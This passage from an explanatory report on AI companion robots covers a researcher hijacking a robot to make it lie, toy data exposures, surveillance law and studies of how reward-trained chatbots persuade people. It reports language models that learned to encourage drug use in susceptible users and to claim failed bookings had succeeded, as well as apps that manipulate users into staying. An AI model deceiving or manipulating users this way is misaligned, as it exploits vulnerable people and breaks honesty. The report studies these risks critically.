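The Verge then tested whether Azdoufal could access a new user's conversations. LiFO's *Το ρομπότ που άκουγε τα μυστικά των παιδιών είχε 13 εκατομμύρια συνομιλίες* (2026) names the reporter as Sean Hollister. He bought an Eiliko in August and talked to it for ten minutes the next day. When he asked whether it ever told anyone else what he said, it replied, "Your secrets are safe with me." Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes.

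The reply was false, but the robot could have produced it without anyone at Energize Lab writing it. A language model playing a friendly character tends to give friendly answers, and it cannot inspect the company's servers. A robot's assurances about privacy are therefore not evidence of how its maker treats the data, though they may still lead people to tell the robot more.

Azdoufal could also change what Hollister's Eiliko said by altering its memory and the way its language model responded. The robot then called Hollister "Martha", told him that a car crash had killed his parents and claimed that the Earth is flat. When he said a teacher had taught him otherwise, it answered, "Your teacher is wrong, the Earth is flat, I verified it myself." In a later test, it gave him sexually explicit and coercive commands. Azdoufal said that an attacker could make similar changes to every Eiliko at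 once.

Some of the altered robot's safeguards still worked. It warned against getting into a stranger's car, and when Hollister asked whether vaccines cause autism, it said it was still learning about the topic. Designers can evidently build in safeguards for a few dangerous subjects, but nobody had foreseen a lie about his parents.

Energize Lab would not answer questions about the exposure, TechSpot reports.

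These demonstrations showed that strangers could have rewritten the memory and speech of a robot already on sale. They were done on a reporter who knew what was going on, and they do not show that anyone had misused the data or altered a customer's robot. The changes, such as talk of a flat Earth, were deliberately easy to notice. Someone who wanted to influence Ruth might instead make her robot a little less enthusiastic about her daughter, and she would have no reason to suspect that an outsider had changed it.

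Azdoufal reached functions that were already part of Energize Lab's system, so the company's own staff could presumably have used them too.

### Other toys and robots

A similar problem occurred at Bondu, which makes talking stuffed dinosaurs for children aged three to nine. The company left more than 50,000 chat logs open to almost anyone, along with names, birth dates and family details. Two security researchers discovered this within minutes, according to Intelligibberish's *An AI Dinosaur Toy Exposed 50,000 Children's Private Conversations*. HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids* reports that the company quickly closed the gap and found no sign that anyone but the researchers had used it.

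Miko, which makes AI-powered toys, exposed thousands of its toys' replies to children, often with the child's name. The company took the data down after two US senators wrote to it, according to *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office. The senators had first sent Miko questions in December 2025, and in February Senator Marsha Blackburn's office (2026) published a letter requesting further answers.

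An intruder who takes over a robot that moves can choose what to look at. Before he examined Eiliko, Azdoufal had found that he could control nearly 7,000 robot vacuum cleaners in 24 countries. Fortune (2026) reports that he could watch through their cameras, switch on their microphones and compile floor plans of the homes, and that he reported the flaw instead of exploiting it. Which?'s *Enabot Ebo Air smart robot hacking flaw found, and fixed* describes a similar flaw in a small home robot. An attacker could have driven it around, filmed the family and spoken to them without the owners knowing that someone had taken it over.

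It is hard to say how common such flaws are, because researchers tend to publish the attacks that worked. The best check on this bias is an audit of ten connected toys that the Mozilla Foundation commissioned from the security company 7ASecurity. Mozilla chose the toys because they were popular, not because anyone suspected them of having flaws. The auditors found widespread weaknesses and concluded that outsiders could misuse many of the toys to spy on families or manipulate what children see and hear.

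Weaknesses are more common than known attacks, though. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), a round-up from 4 December, lists new flaws in a humanoid robot, vacuum cleaners and a robot dog, some still unfixed. But it rates the practical risk to most British households as small, and recommends installing updates and putting such devices on a separate Wi-Fi network.

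### Could the law make a robot an informant?

Police in many countries can already use a court order to obtain stored data, including anything a maker keeps about Ruth. Who can get the data also depends on where the servers are. TechSpot reports that Eiliko can store conversations in China, where the law obliges companies to assist the intelligence services. No public evidence suggests that Chinese officials have read any of these conversations.

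Akalin and Giaretta's broader concern is a duty to watch everyone. In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a regulation, which critics call "Chat Control", against child sexual abuse material online. The original version would have let a court order a messaging service to scan its users' communications, including encrypted ones, for such material. More than 800 experts signed a statement against the proposal.

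The argument that this could affect a care robot has several steps:

1. The proposal covers "interpersonal communications services", which let people exchange information directly over a network. A robot that carries video calls between Ruth and her daughter could count as one, and if anyone can buy it, it is also "publicly available", as the proposal requires.
2. The proposal also covers services that store information at a user's request, such as a video note that Ruth records for her carer.
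3. A provider cannot pick out illegal material without examining the legal material too, so it would have to scan everything.
4. Providers must assess the risk that remains after they have taken precautions. That risk never falls to zero, so there is always a case for more monitoring.
5. A robot picks up faces, gestures and the room as well as words, and its software interprets them. Scanning it would reveal far more than scanning text messages.

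Akalin and Giaretta add that a built-in scanner gives attackers another way in, which is a serious worry given how poorly some makers protect the data they already have.

The first step is the weakest. The definition leaves out services in which communication is only a minor, ancillary feature, and a court might decide that video calls are such a feature on a robot whose main purpose is to keep Ruth company. It is also unclear whether the definition would cover what Ruth says to the robot, since no second person takes part. Her most private remarks might therefore fall outside the rules unless the robot stored them in a way that counted as hosting. The proposal does not mention robots, and Akalin and Giaretta present their paper as a warning rather than a prediction.

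The proposal has also become milder. In December 2025, the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states, adopted a version without compulsory scanning. Akalin and Giaretta argue that providers would still have to assess and reduce risks, and might scan "voluntarily" to prove that they had done enough. When they wrote, in early 2026, the Council, the European Parliament and the Commission were still negotiating the final text. European law did not then require any robot to report on its owner, and a future requirement would depend on the final wording and a broad reading of it.

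### Keeping the data in the robot

A maker can avoid many of these problems by not collecting the data. If each Eiliko had stored its conversations only in its own memory, Azdoufal could not have searched 13 million of them in one place, and police with a court order would have had to go to Ruth's home instead of to a company. Software in the robot could also turn speech into text and immediately delete the audio, so no recording of a crying baby would remain.

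This has drawbacks. A model small enough to run on a cheap robot is worse at conversation than one in a data centre, and more powerful chips raise the price and drain the battery. SwitchBot's Kata Friends, a bear-like robot pet on wheels with a camera in its nose, runs AI features on the device and costs $700, nearly 12 times as much as Eiliko. Much of that pays for its motors and larger body, so the price is a poor guide to the cost of the computing alone. Ruth would also lose her robot's memories if it broke and she had no backup, and anyone who stole it might be able to read them.

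Some data has to leave the home, because a robot can't alert Ruth's daughter to a fall without sending a message. But the message need only say that Ruth has fallen. For conversation, a maker could similarly process sound and images in the home and send the language model only the text it needs for the next reply, without Ruth's name. The model's supplier would still see what she said, but neither the supplier nor the maker would need to keep it.

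The maker also keeps a good deal of control over a robot that processes data locally. Davis (2026), in *SwitchBot Kata Friends AI Pet Review*, praises the robot's on-device features but calls it "useless if you don't pay up" because SwitchBot requires a subscription for other features. A company that can switch features on and off, or install an update, can change how a robot behaves without receiving any recordings from it.

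### The rules now in force

Several laws already apply to companion robots, though legislators wrote none of them specifically for these machines.

| Law | Where and when it applies | Main duties for a robot's maker |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | EU, since 2018; the UK has its own version | Have a legal basis for each use of personal data, meet stricter conditions for health data, keep data secure, and let people see, correct and delete it |
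| Security rules under the Radio Equipment Directive | EU, since August 2025 | Build protection for personal data and privacy into internet-connected wireless products, including toys |
| Cyber Resilience Act | EU; reporting duties since September 2026, most others from December 2027 | Give authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw; later, design products securely and supply security updates |
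| Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act | UK, since April 2024 | Avoid default passwords that are easy to guess or shared by all units, provide a contact for reporting flaws, and state how long security updates will last |
| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) | US, since 2000; companies had until April 2026 to comply with stricter rules | Get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting data from children under 13, run a written security programme, and limit how long data is kept |

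The GDPR helps most with user models, because an inference about an identifiable person counts as personal data. If Ruth lived in the EU, she could demand a copy of her profile, find the entry "lonely" and have it corrected, but she would first have to suspect that such an entry existed. The GDPR also applies to companies elsewhere that sell to people in the EU, although a European regulator may struggle to collect a fine from a small firm in China.

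The United States has no comparable general federal privacy law, so adults there have fewer specific rights than children. COPPA covers services that are aimed at children or whose operators know they are dealing with a child, and a company whose database lists a user's age as eight would struggle to claim it didn't know. The 52-year-old in the same database would rely mainly on state laws and on the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices.

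WinFuture's *USA verbieten ausländische Roboter und damit auch Staubsauger* (2026) reported in July that the US government was also banning imports of foreign robots, including vacuum cleaners, citing the risk of espionage. WinFuture calls the espionage risk a pretext for moving production to the United States. A ban based on origin does not stop a domestic company from leaving its database open.

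The product security laws mainly keep strangers out of the robot. They do not prevent a maker from rewriting its own robot's instructions, because the maker has legitimate access. The GDPR partly limits this, since a company that collects data for one purpose may not freely use it for another. If Ruth's robot stores her remarks about her late husband so it can talk with her about him, the maker would need a separate legal basis to use them to sell her a card evening.

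## How a robot could learn when and how to influence someone

A company or an intruder could instruct a robot to steer its owner, but the robot's software can also learn to do this without such an instruction. If it tries different suggestions and records which ones succeed, it can learn, for example, to ask Ruth on Sunday evenings.

### The learning loop

For such software, influence is a choice that it makes again and again, in four steps:

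1. It estimates Ruth's state from her user model and the latest sensor readings, for example "at home, evening, lonely".
2. It picks an action, such as suggesting a call to her daughter, starting a chat or staying silent.
3. It observes the result and turns it into a number, the reward. The objective determines what counts, which might be minutes of use, walks taken, or a "yes" when the robot later asks whether she was glad.
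4. It updates its estimate of how well that action works in that state.

The simplest rule for the second step is:

π(s) = argmaxₐ E[r | s, a]

Here s is the state, a is an action and r is the reward. E[r | s, a] is the expected reward, the average reward the software predicts if it takes action a in state s. Argmax selects the action with the highest expected reward. The policy, π, is the resulting rule that assigns an action to every state.

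A common method for the fourth step is to move the old estimate a fraction of the way towards the new result. If the estimate for a chat is 40 minutes and the chat lasts 60, a fraction of one-tenth raises the estimate to 42. The software also has to try an apparently worse action now and then to detect wrong estimates, so Ruth would in effect be taking part in a long series of small experiments.

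With a language model, the possible actions include every sentence the robot could speak. The software can have the model draft several replies, score each with a second model that predicts the reward, and speak the highest-scoring one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes this method, called best-of-N, where N is the number of drafts. The language model needs no retraining. The larger N is, the more strongly the method favours replies that score well.

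A robot with ElliQ's 30 to 45 contacts a day would have 900 to 1,350 results to learn from after 30 days, though far fewer for any one state. It could also start with results from thousands of other owners.

The software's label for Ruth's state doesn't have to be true to be useful. Perhaps "lonely" actually picks out the days when her hearing aid is failing. If she accepts more invitations on those days, the label still helps the software choose when to offer one. The poor accuracy of emotion detection therefore protects her less than one might expect.

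### Why the long chat can win

Suppose the software has classed Ruth as lonely this evening and has two options. If it suggests a call to her daughter, she will use the robot for 5 minutes, and there is a 0.8 chance that she later approves. If it starts a long chat, she will use it for 40 minutes, and the chance of approval is 0.3. Let the reward be the minutes of use plus w for each approval, so that w is the number of minutes one approval is worth. The expected rewards are:

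- Call: 5 + 0.8w
- Chat: 40 + 0.3w

The two scores are equal when 0.5w = 35, so w = 70. If the designers ignore approval and set w to 0, the chat scores 40 and the call scores 5. At w = 50, the chat still scores higher, 55 to 45. The robot suggests the call only when w exceeds 70. At w = 100, for example, the call scores 85 and the chat scores 70.

A team could set w to 50 in good faith, thinking it generous to count one approval as 50 minutes of use. No one on the team has to want Ruth to speak to her daughter less often, and the code doesn't have to mention her daughter. The result also depends on what counts as use. If Ruth makes a half-hour call through the robot and the software counts those minutes too, the call scores 35 + 0.8w, which is the highest score once w exceeds 10.

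The formula has no term for how the robot keeps Ruth talking. A long chat need not be manipulation, since she may simply enjoy it. But if mentioning her late husband kept her talking by making her feel guilty, the formula would also favour mentioning him.

### When the robot changes what Ruth wants

So far, a high enough w protects Ruth because her approval counts against the long chats. This assumes that the chats do not affect what she approves of. Suppose that w is 100 and that after 30 long chats Ruth is so used to the robot's company that her chance of approving rises from 0.3 to 0.9. A chat now earns 130 points, while a call still earns 85. Each of the first 30 chats earns 15 points fewer than a call, a shortfall of 450 in total. Each later chat earns 45 more than a call, so ten more chats make up the difference. Software that counts only tonight's points would suggest the call, while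 software that plans for more than 40 such evenings would start with the chats. Ruth would end up sincerely approving of the chats as a result of the robot's influence.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for this process, in which a system's own objective gradually becomes the user's preference. Ruth, for example, might eventually ask for the chats herself.

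Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the problem a mathematical form. The usual model of a machine that makes decisions has one fixed reward function. They add a variable θ (theta) for the person's "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person judges an outcome. Two functions then describe what happens:

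- R(θ, s, a, s′) is the rating that a person in cognitive state θ gives when the machine takes action a in situation s and situation s′ follows.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the action leads to the new situation s′ and the new cognitive state θ′.

The second function allows the machine's action to change the person who rates it. In one of the paper's examples, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, he rates being shown them at −100. Once they have made him a conspiracy theorist, he rates each further one at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them loses 100 points at the first step, breaks even at the second and is ahead from the third. By that measure, the best policy is to convert Bob and continue showing him conspiracy theories.

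The difficulty is to decide which Bob should count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers, which the table applies to Ruth.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Ruth's at each moment | Can reward the robot for making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Ruth's at the end, about the whole period | Ignores her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Ruth's at the start | Can hold her to wishes she would have outgrown |
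| Natural shifts | Ruth's as it would have developed without the robot | Gives up on helping her develop further, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Ruth's at each moment, provided her preferences develop as they would have without the robot | May leave the robot with almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | Ruth's about the next step only | Misses harm that comes later |
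| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous benefit | Every version of Ruth must find the robot at least as good as an inactive one | Often only inaction qualifies |

Each of the eight either allows influence the person might object to or makes the machine too cautious to be much use. Having the software plan over a shorter period isn't a complete remedy either. It would rule out the 40-evening scheme, but it can also make the software miss harm that comes later. A misleading headline, for instance, gets a click today but loses the reader's trust over the following weeks. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer planning periods partly to avoid such clickbait.

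These toy examples use numbers chosen to make a point, so they prove that each objective can fail, but not that it usually will. Carroll and colleagues also observe that people manage to help friends whose wishes change without any theory of which wishes should count. A robot might also manage to help acceptably without one. But their argument applies even to a designer who cares only about Ruth's welfare, because that designer would still have to decide which of her changing wishes to serve.

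*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both in a single step and in total, compared with how those preferences would have developed under some baseline. For Ruth, the natural baseline is her life without the robot. Nobody can observe that, although a study of similar people without robots could provide an average.

The best evidence on how easily such preferences change in practice comes from text chatbots. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues asked 2,028 British adults to talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. By adjusting the model's internal activity, they made some versions "relationship-seeking", with jokes, apparent feelings and signs of interest in a bond, and others cool and formal.

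In the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who had talked with the relationship-seeking versions ended the month about 6 points more eager to seek AI companionship in future. In a separate group who had only one conversation, the version they used made no significant difference a month later. The relationship-seeking versions did not measurably improve emotional or social health.

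These average effects are modest. Among participants, 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, and the relationship-seeking versions produced about one extra case for every 23 people. Giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations made little difference to most results. This is evidence against the idea that a detailed user model is what makes an artificial companion hard to give up, at least within a month.

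### What training on feedback has produced

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model could learn to manipulate users without being asked to. The researchers took a small model that already had safety training and repeatedly retrained it on conversations marked with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Other language models played the users. Some users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and rewarded encouragement. Others wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and they could not see that it had. After a few rounds of training, the model encouraged drug use and told users that failed bookings had gone through.

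The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy-like conversations susceptible, while the rest rewarded good advice. The model learned to identify the susceptible users from their background descriptions. It encouraged harmful behaviour in them and behaved properly with everyone else. Their descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted when the researchers removed those hints. A companion robot's user model contains many similar cues, such as Eiliko's entry about one user's distrust of relatives.

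Countermeasures worked only in part. Adding safety examples had little effect, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead began to talk users out of making them. Standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, often failed to detect the change.

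The experiment's main weakness is that its simulated users rewarded harmful replies by design. The experiment shows that a model can learn to find susceptible people if they exist and give such feedback, but not how many real people would give it. The researchers also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but this was too unstable to produce more harm than training over short ones. Patient influence over 40 evenings is therefore technically conceivable, but this experiment did not produce it.

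Feedback from real people has had milder effects. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot partly on the heart symbols users could attach to its replies. The reward combined helpfulness, safety and the predicted chance of a heart, and the researchers varied the weight on hearts much as Ruth's designers might vary w. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version with no weight on hearts, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Its tone became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

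It also learned to say "bye" too often. The word appeared in 0.7% of replies without the extra training and in 2.8% with the heaviest weight, sometimes turn after turn. People often give a heart as they leave, so saying "bye" became an unintended way to collect hearts. This ended conversations early, whereas a reward based on minutes would encourage longer ones. Han and colleagues do not report any targeting of vulnerable users.

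Competition for an audience can also make a model less honest. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful content, such as false product claims, increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one of the exceptions, disinformation in one model's social media posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, although it rose from 1.7% to 4.8% in the other's. The models wrote for a general audience rather than for one person they had observed for months.

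The largest study of real conversations supports Carroll and colleagues' worry about relying on later approval. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort people's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average.

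Ratings were well below average when people had acted on Claude's words and, in many cases, said they regretted it. But ratings stayed above average when people had apparently adopted false beliefs. So asking Ruth the next day whether she was glad would catch some bad advice, but could miss influence that had changed her beliefs.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard preference model, which developers use to score replies during training. On 360 prompts designed to invite such distortion, choosing the replies the model scored highest had little effect on the problem. So training on human preferences does not inevitably produce manipulation, but it may not remove it.

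### What companion products are built to increase

None of the systems in these experiments had a body or a camera, or spent a year with the same person. But companies have openly built companion chatbots for engagement. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) measures the performance of XiaoIce, a chatbot released in China in 2014, by its average session length, which had reached 23 turns. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company Chai Research trained a model on users' behaviour to score replies, then rejected low-scoring ones before users saw them. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and user retention rose by more than 30%.

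The most detailed account comes from Meta. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) say they aim to improve the "breadth" and "depth" of engagement with social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Breadth reflects how regularly people use a chatbot. Depth is the amount of use among those who use it, though the formula doesn't specify whether use is measured in minutes, messages or something else.

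The main reward came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. Another model predicted whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, and its predictions helped select training examples. Meta also screened the models for safety. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Each test lasted seven days, too short to detect the kind of change that Kirk and colleagues found over four weeks.

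Olof-Ors and Smit (2025) argue in *Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust* that human-like AI suits businesses that profit from data and attention, because people confide in something they regard as a friend and keep coming back. They did not measure this effect, and how well their argument applies to a robot depends on who pays for it. Eiliko has no subscription, so an extra hour of chat adds to its maker's computing bill and brings in no fee. ElliQ's maker loses income when an owner cancels, so it has a reason to want owners to keep using the robot. A public agency that pays for the robots could ask for a different measure of success, such as how often owners speak to their families.

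The way Meta's chatbots learn is not evidence that ElliQ or Eiliko learns in the same way. A robot can choose its suggestions by fixed rules, with no reward to maximise. Intuition Robotics' code of ethics restricts selling and family caregivers' goals, but a company could keep such promises whatever the value of w. To work out whether a robot would favour the chat or the call, an outsider would need to know which events earn a reward, what weight each has, the period over which the software adds up rewards, and whether it learns from each owner separately.

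A maker that trains nothing itself can still get these tendencies from the language model it rents. *Position* (2026) cites OpenAI's withdrawal of overly flattering updates as a sign that training for short-term approval can work against users' long-term interests. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. If the supplier replaces the model behind Ruth's robot, the robot may suddenly become warmer and more flattering, even though its maker didn't choose the change.

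## How well robots and chatbots persuade

Software that learns from its successes can steer Ruth only if some of what it tries works on people. Experiments show that chatbots can often persuade people with words alone, sometimes without the person noticing. The evidence that having a body makes a robot more persuasive is weaker, and few researchers have followed the same people for more than a few weeks.

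### Language models compared with people

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared language models with human persuaders. The studies had 17,422 participants, mostly from English-speaking countries, and covered subjects such as vaccination, politics and propaganda. Participants read a single short text in some studies and exchanged several messages with the model or a person in others.

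The studies measured persuasion on different scales, so the researchers converted the results to Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one. The combined result was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), so the models were, on average, about as persuasive as people.

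The results behind the average vary a lot, and about three-quarters of that variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. When the researchers analysed several features together, models did better in conversations than in single texts, by about half a standard deviation. But that analysis estimated the effects of five features from only 12 results. The old GPT-3 models also appeared more persuasive than GPT-4 in it, which suggests that its estimates partly reflect quirks of individual studies.

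Nearly half of the participants came from one research project on politics. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all those in the analysis. The human persuaders were strangers to the participants, so the result does not mean that a robot would be as persuasive as Ruth's daughter. But a machine only as persuasive as a stranger could still have a lot of influence if it talks to someone every day.

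### Chatbots with a hidden aim

In some experiments, the chatbot had a goal that participants did not know about. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people several invented situations, each with four options. Some participants chose a product, such as a fitness tracker, and others chose a way of coping with an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. One option was good for them and the other three were harmful, for example buying a product that probably did not exist or blaming themselves entirely. Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

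One version of the chatbot was meant to help. A second had secret instructions to promote a particular harmful option, and a third had the same instructions plus a list of manipulation techniques from psychology. With the second version, participants switched to a harmful option in about 61% of product decisions and 42% of emotional ones. With the helpful version, they did so in 28% or 36% of product decisions (both figures appear in the paper) and 13% of emotional ones.

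The list of techniques made almost no difference to how often people switched. A company would therefore need little expertise to build a manipulative chatbot, although both manipulative versions were also told to consider the person's vulnerabilities. The version with the list mostly used pleasant techniques. In emotional decisions, it tried to make the person feel good in 46% of its replies and used guilt in only 5%.

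Nothing was at stake in these choices, and the products had no brand names that might have made people more careful. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people who regularly read e-books choose a Kindle book that they would actually receive after the experiment. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored.

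On an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22% of participants chose one, about as many as expected by chance. Slightly more, 27%, chose one when a chatbot showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61% did. Five leading models from different companies had similar effects.

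Because the sponsorship was random, the promoted books were no better than the rest. Yet people who had talked with a persuasive chatbot were about as likely as others to keep their book when the researchers offered a dollar instead. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points, from roughly a third.

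Many readers would be happy with any of several books, so their choice is easy to influence. Accepting an invitation to an online card evening may be a similar choice. The experiment is weaker evidence that a chatbot could change a decision Ruth cares deeply about, such as how often she sees her daughter.

### Does personal data make a chatbot more persuasive?

Sabour and colleagues cannot answer this question, because they gave every version of their chatbot, including the helpful one, the participant's personality scores. In the meta-analysis, only one of the seven studies used personal data to tailor messages.

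*Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) describes a more direct test. In an online experiment, 113 people made decisions about fitness, nutrition and investment by dividing resources between several options. A chatbot based on GPT-4 then tried to change how they had divided them. The researchers varied the information they gave the chatbot about the participant, the subject and itself.

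Participants followed the chatbot's advice more closely when it had information about them, including their demographic details, their tendency to conform, their interest in the task and transcripts of their earlier conversations. This information seemed to work mainly by improving their attitude to the chatbot, which improved their attitude to its message. Facts about the topic also made the chatbot more persuasive. Instructions to be outgoing and assertive had no significant effect, though the sample may have been too small to detect one.

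A companion robot's user model contains much the same information, so this result is relevant to Ruth. However, the experiment was fairly small, used one older model, and measured the effect within a single study rather than over months. Persuasion also doesn't always require personal data, since some messages work even when everyone receives the same one.

### Messages that keep people from leaving

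People sometimes say goodbye to a chatbot as they would to a person. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found goodbyes in 12% to 23% of conversations, depending on the service, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. When a user says goodbye, the software can detect that they are about to leave and try to delay them.

The researchers tested whether six popular companion apps do this. They had a language model play the user, chat briefly and say goodbye, 200 times on each app. On PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai and Chai, 374 of the 1,000 replies contained what the researchers classed as emotional manipulation. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, produced none. The test does not show whether the companies wanted these replies or the language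 models learned them from training data or user-written characters.

The researchers then measured how such replies affect people. In their main experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a chatbot for 15 minutes and then sent it a goodbye. Each received one of six replies and could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Type of reply | What the chatbot wrote | Average time until leaving | Average number of further messages |
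|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | Wished the person a calm day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Curiosity | Said it wanted to tell them one more thing | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Restraint | Described grabbing the person's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressure to answer | Complained that it had not had an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Leaving too soon | Said they had only just started to get to know each other | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
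| Neediness | Said it existed only for the person | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

According to the paper's summary, such replies increased engagement by up to 14 times, but only the number of messages rose by close to that much. The time people stayed rose about sixfold, an increase of 82 seconds.

People stayed because they were curious or because the reply annoyed them enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain the effect, and neither did guilt, perhaps because people had met the chatbot only 15 minutes earlier. The researchers read 250 conversations that had continued after the goodbye, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, including one who offered to come back after eight in the evening.

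A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the plain goodbye with the curiosity message after either 5 or 15 minutes of conversation. The length made no difference, so the curiosity message seems to work even without a relationship. Guilt may be different, because Ruth could feel bad about leaving a robot she has lived with for a year, even though the participants did not feel bad about leaving a new chatbot.

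A robot could also act earlier than an app. It might notice Ruth getting up from her chair and, before she has said goodbye, say that it has something to tell her. Existing sensors could make this possible, but the experiments did not test it.

### What a robot's body adds

Research on persuasive robots predates today's language models. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change*, describe a review by Liu and colleagues of 60 experiments. These most often varied how the robot communicated, the type of interaction, the robot's social character, the context and the persuasive strategy. Until 2019, most used abstract tasks, such as a game about surviving in a desert, so they reveal little about how people respond to a robot's advice on their own lives.

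In many older experiments, a hidden person controlled the robot, a setup researchers call the Wizard of Oz method. It ensures that every participant sees the same behaviour, so it can show how people react to a gesture, but not whether a robot's own software would choose a good moment to make one.

In their 2026 paper, Vonschallen and colleagues cite older studies in which robots were more persuasive when they looked at the person, gestured, moved their heads or showed emotion in their faces. The speed, pitch and tone of the voice mattered too. The paper also points out that single features of a message usually have only small effects on persuasion.

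Xu and colleagues reviewed 39 studies of robots that promote healthy behaviour. The robot used gestures in seven of the studies, made eye contact in five, and moved closer to the person in four. Robots usually combined these with other strategies, so it is hard to work out what each contributed. Touch was rare. One robot offered a fist bump as a reward, and another played a clapping game, but neither example shows that being touched makes people more likely to follow advice.

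Researchers can test whether a robot's body matters by comparing a robot in the room with the same robot on a screen or in virtual reality. *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025) combined such comparisons and found no significant difference in how human-like the robot seemed, how strongly people felt that it was a social presence, or how engaged they were. Each analysis used nine to eleven studies after outliers were removed.

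The results do not rule out a moderate difference in engagement, because the confidence interval ran from a correlation of about 0.4 in one direction to 0.04 in the other. The participants were also young, averaging about 30 years old, and Esterwood and colleagues did not analyse persuasion.

Other evidence favours physical robots. The 2026 review by Xu and colleagues cites experiments in which people were more likely to comply with a physical robot than with a character that had no body. Esterwood and colleagues describe an earlier meta-analysis by Roesler and colleagues, which found that physical robots did better on objective measures, such as behaviour, but not on people's own ratings. A body might therefore affect people's behaviour without changing how they rate the robot. Esterwood and colleagues looked for the same pattern in engagement and did not find it.

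These laboratory comparisons also leave out one of the main practical advantages of a body, more opportunities to persuade. Participants spend the same amount of time with the robot as with the screen. At home, Ruth would have to open an app to talk to a chatbot, but her robot can speak whenever she is in the room. She might hear many more suggestions from the robot, even if each were no more persuasive than the same words on a screen.

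### Robots that argue and robots that sound certain

Language models now let robots generate their own arguments. In *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots*, Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues (2025) report a pilot study with Pepper, a humanoid robot that used a version of GPT-4. Twelve participants divided money between fictional charities, lessons between school subjects, and ingredients between food groups. After each decision, Pepper argued for the option that had received the least.

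Participants followed 22 of Pepper's 36 suggestions: 9 of 12 about food, 7 of 12 about school subjects and 6 of 12 about charities. Their general attitudes to these topics did not change. Pepper usually asked for something small, such as moving 10 francs out of 100, and paid compliments whether or not people agreed with it.

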